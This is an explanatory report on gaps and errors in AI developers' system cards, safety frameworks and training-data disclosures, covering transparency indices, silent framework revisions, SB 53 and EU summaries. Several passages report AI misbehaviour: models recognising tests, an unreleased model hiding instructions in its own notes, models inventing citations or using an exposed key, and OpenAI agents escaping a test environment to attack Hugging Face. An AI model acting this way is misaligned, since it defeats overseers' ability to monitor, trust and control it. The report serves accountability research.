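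## What do model cards and system cards leave out or get wrong?

Most of the evidence behind a system card stays inside the company, so outside researchers have mainly counted the topics that cards cover. They have found that most developers report a lot about what their models can do, less about risks and safeguards, and very little about training data. Few false statements have been found, but outsiders have checked only a tiny share of what developers publish.

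### A hundred questions for each company

The best-known scores come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group led from Stanford University has published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can build on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

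Seven companies wrote their own answers, and the researchers pieced together answers for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by about ten points.

A company earns a point on the index for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is true, so the index measures coverage and, to some extent, specificity. In earlier editions, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

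The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Apart from the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs), no company scored above 46.

### Why the fall is smaller than it looks

Stanford HAI's own announcement, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, notes that the criteria changed in 2025. Fifty-five of the 100 questions were new, the researchers adapted another 36 from old ones, and only nine were unchanged. Four companies entered the index for the first time, and their average score was 21.5.

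Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Companies that write their own reports score about twice as high on the index as the rest, partly because they can add facts that no outsider could have found.

The nine companies that the researchers scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. Among them, the fall was therefore about six points, not 17. Six companies have appeared in all three editions:

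| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The rise in 2024 was also partly due to a change in method. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, but in 2024 they let companies submit reports containing new information. On average, a company released information on about 17 of the 100 questions for the first time. Much of what was missing earlier must have been left out by choice, since these companies had the information and were willing to publish it when asked.

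Part of the decline in 2025 is real, because some companies gave less information on the same subject than they had the year before. AI21 Labs had reported using 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, but in 2025 it gave no figure. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Its system cards also covered some subjects in less detail. The card for GPT-4 described how human reviewers and automated systems caught people who broke the usage rules, but the card for o3, a 2025 model, included little on this beyond a remark that the model can refuse to make certain images.

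Companies at least admitted some of these gaps. Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence, saying that the information was proprietary. Readers can see from even this boilerplate that something is missing, which they can't from a card that skips the subject. Google gave more specific reasons, arguing, for example, that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

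Stanford does not appear to have published a 2026 edition of the index as of early December 2026, and the existing scores are quickly becoming outdated. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection, listed 28 models from nine developers in November 2026. The index had scored only one of them, o3.

### Long lists, few results

Wan and colleagues asked similar questions about capabilities, risks and safeguards, and the answers show where the reporting stops.

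| Number of the 13 companies that | Capabilities | Risks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed the ones they had worked on or considered | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Published test results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly every company published test results for capabilities, which help to sell the model. Most could also list the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before releasing the model and published the results with it. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits if they report risks. Similarly, in British modern slavery statements, more companies claim to assess risks than describe what they found.

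Companies scored lowest for information on the make-up of their training data, such as its size and languages, with an average of 15 per cent of the available points. They averaged 25 per cent for information on how people use their models and 26 per cent for computing power. They scored highest on safeguards for businesses that build on the model (75 per cent), followed by release practices and rules for users (69 per cent each). All 13 published their terms of use, which companies have legal reasons to do anyway.

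Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic facts about their models, such as size and design. Many companies that publish a model card leave these facts out, although model cards were originally meant to describe the model.

Developers' reports also often leave out effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) looked for seven kinds of social impact in 186 reports by developers on their own models. Each kind was missing from at least half of the reports, and one was missing from 92 per cent.

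Companies do seem to disclose more when asked. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they protect their models from theft, even though they had promised the US government that they would protect them. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections, and some did so for the first time because of the index.

### Different headings and different scores

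Readers also have trouble finding the information that cards do contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. In 2024, a team led by Weixin Liang analysed 32,111 Hugging Face cards and found that developers were most likely to leave the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. In the smaller 2025 sample, more than 90 per cent of cards covered evaluation in some form, and about 65 per cent mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

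Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated scorer. It searches for public documents on a model, and three AI models vote on whether the documents cover each topic in detail, only mention it or omit it. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most companies scored below 60. The biggest gap was in reporting on tests for deception, where the 50 models lost roughly three-quarters of the available points. The next biggest were in hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and child safety.

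xAI ranks near the top in the *Atlas* but is tied for last in the transparency index. The index covers subjects such as training data, costs and usage, about which xAI discloses little. The *Atlas* gives 45 per cent of its weight to safety tests and critical risks, and it came out later, after xAI had documented newer models. Both overall scores mainly reflect which questions the researchers thought important, and neither project tested whether xAI's statements were true.

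### Exact numbers that nobody can challenge

Even test scores, which look like the most specific statements in a card, often come without the details an outsider would need to challenge them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 202 were missing the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers), the maximum length of an answer, or both. OpenAI had published only 27 of the 213 results. Leaderboards and other outsiders had published the rest, so the whole field has this weakness, not just developers.

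When a model card gives a test score without the test settings, the score is less specific than it looks, because almost any outside result is compatible with it. Suppose a developer reports 95 per cent on a maths test and an outsider gets 85 per cent. The developer can reply that it let the model write longer answers or counted the best of several attempts, and nothing in the card contradicts this. If the card had included the settings, the outsider could have used the same ones, and a ten-point gap would have been good evidence of a mistake.

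Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the same 500 maths problems, ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Reuel and colleagues think differences in set-up are the likely cause.

OpenAI's o3 is a similar case. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard maths test. The research group Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and found that it solved about 10 per cent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use. Both figures could well be right, but customers got the model that scored about 10 per cent.

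Developers seem to report even fewer settings than outsiders do. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both published results for the same model on the same test. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. The zero probably exaggerates the problem, because Reuel and colleagues relied largely on a community database and on leaderboards, so they could have missed settings deep in a long system card.

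Even if a report lists every test setting, readers also need to know whether the model saw the test questions during training. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Mistakes that developers have corrected

Anthropic lists corrections at the front of its system cards, and these lists are among the best public evidence of errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 with wrong figures for a test involving impossible coding tasks. Anthropic published the right figures on 5 August in an addendum about its next model but didn't correct the original card until 2 September, so for four weeks the two documents gave different results for the same test.

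Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 misstated the model's training data. It said that the only questions Anthropic had used from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, were the public training questions, but the company had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test questions. Anthropic pointed out in its correction that the reported numbers came from a separate, semi-private set of questions, which it had not used in training. But it also replaced a chart of scores on the public test questions, which readers could have mistaken for results on problems that were new to the model.

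Other corrections were smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first gave a score as 70.7 per cent instead of 70.6. It also misquoted Anthropic's promise to write sabotage risk reports for future "frontier" models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5, leaving out "frontier". Anthropic restored that word a few days later, but the corrected wording in its changelog still lacks "clearly".

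Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May 2026, misstated a test setting. Six days later, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". An outsider who had repeated the test with the published limit might have got a lower score and wrongly suspected Anthropic of exaggerating.

These errors look like the ordinary bugs in software component lists, and none of them made a model seem much safer than it was. All of them come from Anthropic, but like Hewlett Packard with its supplier audits, Anthropic may look worse than its competitors simply because it publishes what it finds. If a company edits a card without saying so, the change won't appear in a changelog. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes of this kind in safety frameworks. Changelogs are also unlikely to reveal deliberate falsehoods, because a company that had lied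 would have little reason to list the lie.

A card can also arrive too late to be useful. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental. Early users had to decide whether to rely on the model before they could read about its safety tests.

### How little outsiders have checked

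Independent checks are rare in Reuel and colleagues' data. Of 49,865 combinations of a model and a test, 98.2 per cent had results from only one party. A developer and an outsider both reported results for only 180, or fewer than four in every thousand. Where several organisations had scored a model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 sets. Without the settings used, nobody can tell which of these disagreements are errors.

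Among published tests that outsiders can run, developers were the only source of results for 0.8 per cent of safety tests, compared with 15.1 per cent of tests in which the model carries out tasks by itself. These figures exclude private tests, which produce many of the most important results in a system card. Anthropic states in its card for Opus 4.5 that it ran most of the tests itself, and it labels the few that outsiders ran. Readers have no other results to compare with the rest.

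Critics can still learn something by reading a card closely. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* examines a standard bias test on which Opus 4.8 scored close to zero, meaning almost no bias. But over recent versions of Claude, accuracy on the questions with a clear answer fell from 88 to 81 to 72 per cent. When Opus 4.8 got one of these wrong, it nearly always said that the answer could not be determined. A model that declines to answer has fewer chances to show bias, so the good score may partly reflect a less useful model. Anthropic published both results, but a busy buyer would probably have noticed only the low bias score.

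The same critique distinguishes between Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's website and the bare model that businesses can build on. Opus 4.8 handled some mental-health conversations badly, mainly when people used it through Anthropic's programming interface without a system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. Anthropic reduced the problem on its website by strengthening the system prompt there, but a business that builds on the bare model would not automatically get that protection. A statement about the safety of "Claude Opus 4.8" can therefore be true of the website version and false of the bare model.

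### What developers themselves do not know

Developers have no reliable answer to some questions about their models. Anthropic's safety framework required it to decide whether Opus 4.5 could fully automate the job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. The model's scores had roughly reached the level at which the company's tests could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could do the job. Their opinion is some evidence, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

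A second threshold, for biological and other weapons, required Anthropic to judge whether Opus 4.5 could raise a second-tier state's bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. In an experiment with experts, the model helped more than earlier versions had, but the resulting plans still contained critical errors. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold either, but admitted that the case was "less clear" than it would like, partly because it had limited access to information about such programmes.

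Most companies that investigated where their minerals came from in 2023 reported that they were "unable to determine" the origin. Anthropic's answer is more useful because it gives a conclusion, the evidence and the reasons for doubt. But Anthropic had a stronger incentive to reach a conclusion. A company can keep selling phones after admitting it doesn't know where the tin came from, whereas an AI developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability may have to add costly protections before it releases the model. When the evidence is uncertain, developers may therefore conclude that a model lacks the ability more often than they should.

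Testing is harder still when a model can recognise a test, because its good behaviour may then reveal little about how it acts elsewhere. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic's staff tried to address this by suppressing the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent being tested. With Opus 4.8, they could not get consistent measurements of the problem. *Claude Opus 4.8*, an outside review, notes that the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors had, while results from Petri, an automated testing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong. Counting a model's remarks about being tested would also miss any case where it recognises a test but doesn't say so.

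Some model behaviour becomes public only months after it happens. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months (Pearl, 2026, *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’*). In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model had slipped instructions to itself into the notes it made to continue a long task. Other models had invented a citation or tried to use an exposed access key. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describes the incidents as models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI plans to publish such reports sooner, even before it has explained or fixed the behaviour. Earlier reports will probably contain more mistakes, but readers will have the reports while the model is still in use.

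An honest developer could easily leave such conduct out of its card if it hasn't noticed it yet. But the 27 cases happened in OpenAI's own training runs, so the company had a better chance of finding them than a phone maker has of tracing where its tin comes from.

The usual wording in safety reports, "we observed no such behaviour", sounds like good news even if hardly anyone looked, whereas "unable to determine" plainly admits that the developer doesn't know. A developer could be more specific by adding how many hours of the model's activity its staff reviewed, and how often their monitoring caught bad behaviour that they had planted as a check.

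## Do developers keep to the safety promises they publish?

Developers often rewrite the promises in their safety frameworks. Since 2023, leading developers have weakened many more of their existing commitments than they have strengthened, and they leave a lot out when they describe the changes. It is harder to tell whether developers follow the version in force. A watchdog group says OpenAI has not followed its framework, OpenAI disagrees, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

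### What the law adds to a promise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) made these frameworks binding on large developers. Each developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but must then follow them. It can change them later if it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how it manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework.

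The exception for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds doesn't protect a sincere but careless claim. It also covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its own framework cannot rely on it for that failure.

The fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly committee, amendments to an earlier draft added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million.

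In the worked example of a developer with an unwelcome test result, publishing the result cost $20 million. If a single $1 million fine were the only cost of lying, that developer would save money by lying even if it knew the state would find out. The law can therefore deter such a developer only if fines for multiple violations add up, or if customers and investors punish a breach much more heavily than the state does.

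### How much changes without notice

*Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how well developers explain changes to their frameworks. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment could be as firm as "we will" or as weak as "we may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what a test result would lead to.

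For each material change, Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu classed the change as announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment or its group without describing what had happened to it. Zhu classed all other changes as silent.

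xAI made four of the 12 revisions and published no account of any of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of silent changes was 64 per cent (252) if partial announcements count as silent, and 30 per cent if they do not.

| Developer | New version published | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
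|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu found across all 12 revisions, including xAI's, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, dropped it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to slightly less than half. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in some way. Without these mixed cases, the 75 per cent figure falls to 70 per cent.

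Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. So companies mentioned the subjects of weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when a commitment had become weaker. The gap on the strict measure appeared in seven of the eight revisions, though some had only two or four strengthenings to compare.

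### One threshold, before and after

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Under the February 2025 version, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to make AI progress much faster, with "2x" the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In September 2025, DeepMind changed the criterion to require that the model "has been used" to make progress much faster than "historical rates".

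Suppose AI progress ran at a speed of 100 in 2020–2024 and 150 in 2026, and a new model then raises it to 210. DeepMind could hardly deny that the model had crossed the threshold under the old wording, because 210 is more than twice 100, but under the new wording it could treat the 2026 speed as the historical rate and argue that a 40 per cent rise is not substantial. The new wording also drops "can", so it no longer clearly covers a model that could have this effect but that nobody has used that way yet.

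Zhu classed this as a material change to a threshold and a weakening. DeepMind's announcement said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions, which would lead most readers to expect a stricter threshold. The change therefore counts as partially announced, and as silent only on the strict measure. DeepMind may have had a good reason for it, since there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research and "2x" could suggest more precision than exists. But the old threshold was specific enough for an outsider to argue that a model had crossed it, and the new one is much less specific.

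A company can say plainly, in one line, that it has weakened a safety promise. In April 2026, Meta's changelog recorded that its measure for models with "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic was less clear in October 2024, when it replaced a commitment to pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind. The new version let the chief executive and another senior official approve temporary measures instead. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account.

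Some changes don't come with a new version number. Zhu found nine cases where a company replaced a file with an altered one under the same label. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta changed which models its framework covered and still called it version 1.1. People with different copies of version 1.1 could therefore disagree about what Meta had promised.

### How far to trust the figures

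Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Versions of Claude helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

In one check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 items. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and how. They agreed less on whether the company had announced the change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum is 0.667. Even so, they found similar shares of silent changes in the sample: 52 and 55 per cent on the strict measure, compared with Zhu's 58 per cent.

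The lenient figure is less reliable than the strict one. It fell from 53 to 30 per cent when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64. Both would have been lower if Zhu had counted whole sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced when the company announced any change in it. The strict figure would then have been 49 per cent and the lenient figure 20. Nobody has done a similar study of revised policies in another industry, so it is unclear whether AI developers announce fewer of their changes than other companies do.

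None of this shows that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the changes they worked on and overlook the rest, which would explain why many changes are left out. It doesn't explain as well why weakenings are less visible, but employees may be prouder of the rules they added. In most cases the company also published both versions in full, so a patient reader could compare them.

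### Did the law make developers more open?

Silence was more common in the five revisions after SB 53 took effect in January 2026 than in the three before. It rose from 60 to 67 per cent on the strict measure and from 23 to 35 per cent on the lenient one.

These numbers cannot show that the law failed or made things worse. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so the two averages describe different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48. There is also no comparison group of similar companies outside the law, and companies knew what it would require months before it took effect. Most importantly, SB 53 requires companies to give a reason for each material change to their frameworks, but they can do so without listing the commitments that changed.

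The law may have weakened some promises, which its supporters did not intend. Microsoft used to promise an internal discussion every six months on how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", according to its changelog. California and the EU both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft seems to have adopted the legal minimum as its standard.

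xAI's revision of June 2026 made 44 material changes. One removed a rule that a model must give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, and put a general criterion of acceptable risk in its place. Zhu found no published account of the revision. If xAI counts as a large developer, and did not publish a justification that Zhu missed, it may have broken the 30-day rule. The law does not define a "material" modification, however, so xAI could dispute that it owed one.

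### Reasons or a list of changes

The EU's Code of Practice asks for slightly more than California does. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office each new version of their framework within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. Zhu argues that this is still too loose, because a company can comply with a line such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive". Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

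Readers learn different things from a justification and a list of changes. DeepMind could have justified its new research threshold by saying that it wanted definitions that fit the latest evidence. That might well be true, but readers wouldn't learn that the 2x figure had been removed. A list would have to include an entry such as "removed the 2x example and the 2020–2024 baseline; weaker". Readers would then know what had changed, but not whether DeepMind had a good reason.

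A list of changes is also much easier to check than the reasons given for them, since nobody outside the company can check whether a stated reason was the real one. Anyone with the old and new texts can look for changes that the company left out, much as researchers compared software component lists with the software. If a company claimed that its list was complete and it was not, that could count as a misleading statement under SB 53.

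Developers who wrote more about a revision did not seem to leave fewer changes silent. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on its revision of February 2026, the largest of the eight, and 58 of the 86 changes were silent on the strict measure. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes silent, but eight revisions are too few to be sure.

The easiest list to produce is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's changelog and version history omitted two of them on the strict measure. A redline doesn't show which edits matter, and in a heavily rewritten document almost every line would be marked. Publishing a short list of material changes alongside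 the redline would mostly solve this problem.

Either kind of list is useful only if the old version stays online. Anthropic wrote a second document to comply with the new laws, and that document's changelog describes four versions. The first three are no longer on the website that hosted them, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

Requiring companies to list their changes could also make frameworks vaguer. A company that must announce every weakened commitment has a reason to make fewer specific ones. If it writes "historical rates" from the start instead of a number, it will never have to announce that it dropped the number. SB 53 has no rule on how specific thresholds must be, and a duty to list changes would work better alongside one.

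### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has more than once accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its older safety policy, required extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. The company admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report released with the model, so customers learned of OpenAI's interpretation only after the company had applied it.

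In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. For three of the four, it describes tiers from 1 to 3. For example, a model at tier 2 for loss of control can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection in many kinds of test.

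*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's next accusation on 14 September. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards assigned a tier for any of the four risks. The group counts these as at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations.

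The accusation is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI did test Astra for cyber risk under the Preparedness Framework and rated it "critical", the highest level. That level's description closely resembles tier 3 in the newer document, so readers can guess the missing tier. They can't guess the tier for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI had no tier to assign for manipulation because it calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and hasn't defined any tiers for it.

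OpenAI's wording also gives it room to argue that it kept its promises. In its framework, OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promises to publish "details" of its risk assessments in system cards or elsewhere, but does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. But OpenAI also says that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk before accepting the remaining risk, and SB 53 separately requires a public summary of the results of such assessments. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, there seems to be little reason for the summary to omit it. If it assigned none, it would have to explain why assigning one was impracticable for three releases in a row.

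Both disputes are about what OpenAI promised, and the two sides seem to agree on what the system cards contain. The threat of a fine gives developers another reason to word their rules loosely, because loose rules are easier to defend. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot use the law to test its reading in court.

### The attorney general's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, but mainly over something else. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI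 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

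The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its cover. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The opening allegations concern the attack and OpenAI's public statements about its testing, not the missing risk tiers, so the case may never settle whether OpenAI should have published those tiers.

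According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly reported six incidents in September. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests the public record was far from complete. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may be able to rebut them, but they give some support to Charnock and colleagues' argument that published claims create a record regulators can use later. In this case, the regulator went back to the record only after an attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it learned what they had done days later, when Hugging Face told it.

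The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had already escaped. If its staff missed the signs, they may have believed what the company said about constant oversight, but the company would find it much harder to claim good faith if they saw the signs and ignored them. Internal messages and monitoring logs could show which happened, and the state can demand them in a lawsuit.

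## Can training-data summaries and signed statements of origin be believed?

Anyone without a state's subpoena power has to rely on what a developer chooses to publish about its training data, and most of what the large developers have published is too vague to be false. The signature on a statement of origin shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement can still be wrong.

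### Twelve questions in California

AB 2013, California's training-data law, lists twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" must cover. The developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, their purpose, and the number and types of data points. It must state whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must say how it cleaned the data, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

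*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers loosened the bill's disclosure requirements after industry groups objected. Amendments replaced "a description" with "a high-level summary" and let developers give dataset sizes as general ranges.

OpenAI and Anthropic both posted disclosures in January 2026. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* touches on all twelve topics in fewer than 300 words. Five of the answers are specific enough that evidence could contradict them: that the datasets contain "trillions of tokens", that they include text, images, audio and video, that collection began in about 2018, that OpenAI first used the data in 2021, and that it uses synthetic data. The other seven commit the company to very little. For example, OpenAI states that some of the data "may be protected by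 copyright", which would be true even if only a tiny fraction were.

Anthropic's disclosure is longer than OpenAI's and goes through the topics one by one. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that Anthropic mentions gathering public web pages with a general-purpose crawler (a program that copies websites automatically), while OpenAI doesn't explain how it collects public data. Neither company names any datasets.

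The extra length did not make Anthropic's answers more specific. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points out that Anthropic put the size of its data at "billions of tokens", although Meta had trained a 2024 model on 15 trillion. Anthropic's wording is not strictly false, since 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but it could lead readers to imagine a dataset thousands of times too small. Anthropic referred readers to its system cards for collection dates, but Johnston found no collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the latest public model. This is a small error, but one of the few in these documents that an outsider could prove.

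Johnston also asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to write a deliberately vague disclosure for an imaginary AI company, and some of its phrases were nearly identical to those in Anthropic's disclosure. Johnston suspects that Claude wrote Anthropic's disclosure too, which could explain some of the shared phrasing. But the imaginary company had no facts to report, so the similarity still suggests that Anthropic's disclosure is mostly boilerplate and contains few facts.

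Goodwin expected other developers to use these first disclosures as a guide, but some had already published their own. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement*, dated 22 December 2025, described the company's sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", a description broad enough to fit nearly any training data.

### The same company on a European form

The EU gives developers less freedom over wording. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains a form with tick boxes and separate fields for each kind of source. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how much difference the form makes.

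| Question | OpenAI in California | OpenAI on the EU form |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, over a million hours each of audio and video |
| When did collection start? | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |
| Which websites? | No answer | Types of site, but no addresses |
| Which crawler? | No answer | GPTBot |
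| Any licensed data? | Data from third-party partners | "Other" |
| Which models made the synthetic data? | No answer | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others |

The European answers are clearly better. They name GPTBot, for example, which a website owner can look for in the site's own records. But OpenAI stayed vague where a precise answer might have harmed it most. On licences, the Commission provided two boxes, "Yes" and "No". OpenAI added a third, "Other", ticked it, and wrote about "broad partnerships" that may include access to private content.

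The Commission also asks developers to list the top 10 per cent of the domain names they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each, though small companies can list fewer. OpenAI instead listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by August 2026, and no developer had named the websites it crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

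Developers can blame some of this on the Commission. In its form, the Commission tells them to "provide a list", but in its explanatory notice it describes a summary "in a summarised narrative form". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was also unclear whether the 10 per cent applied to each type of content or to all of it together.

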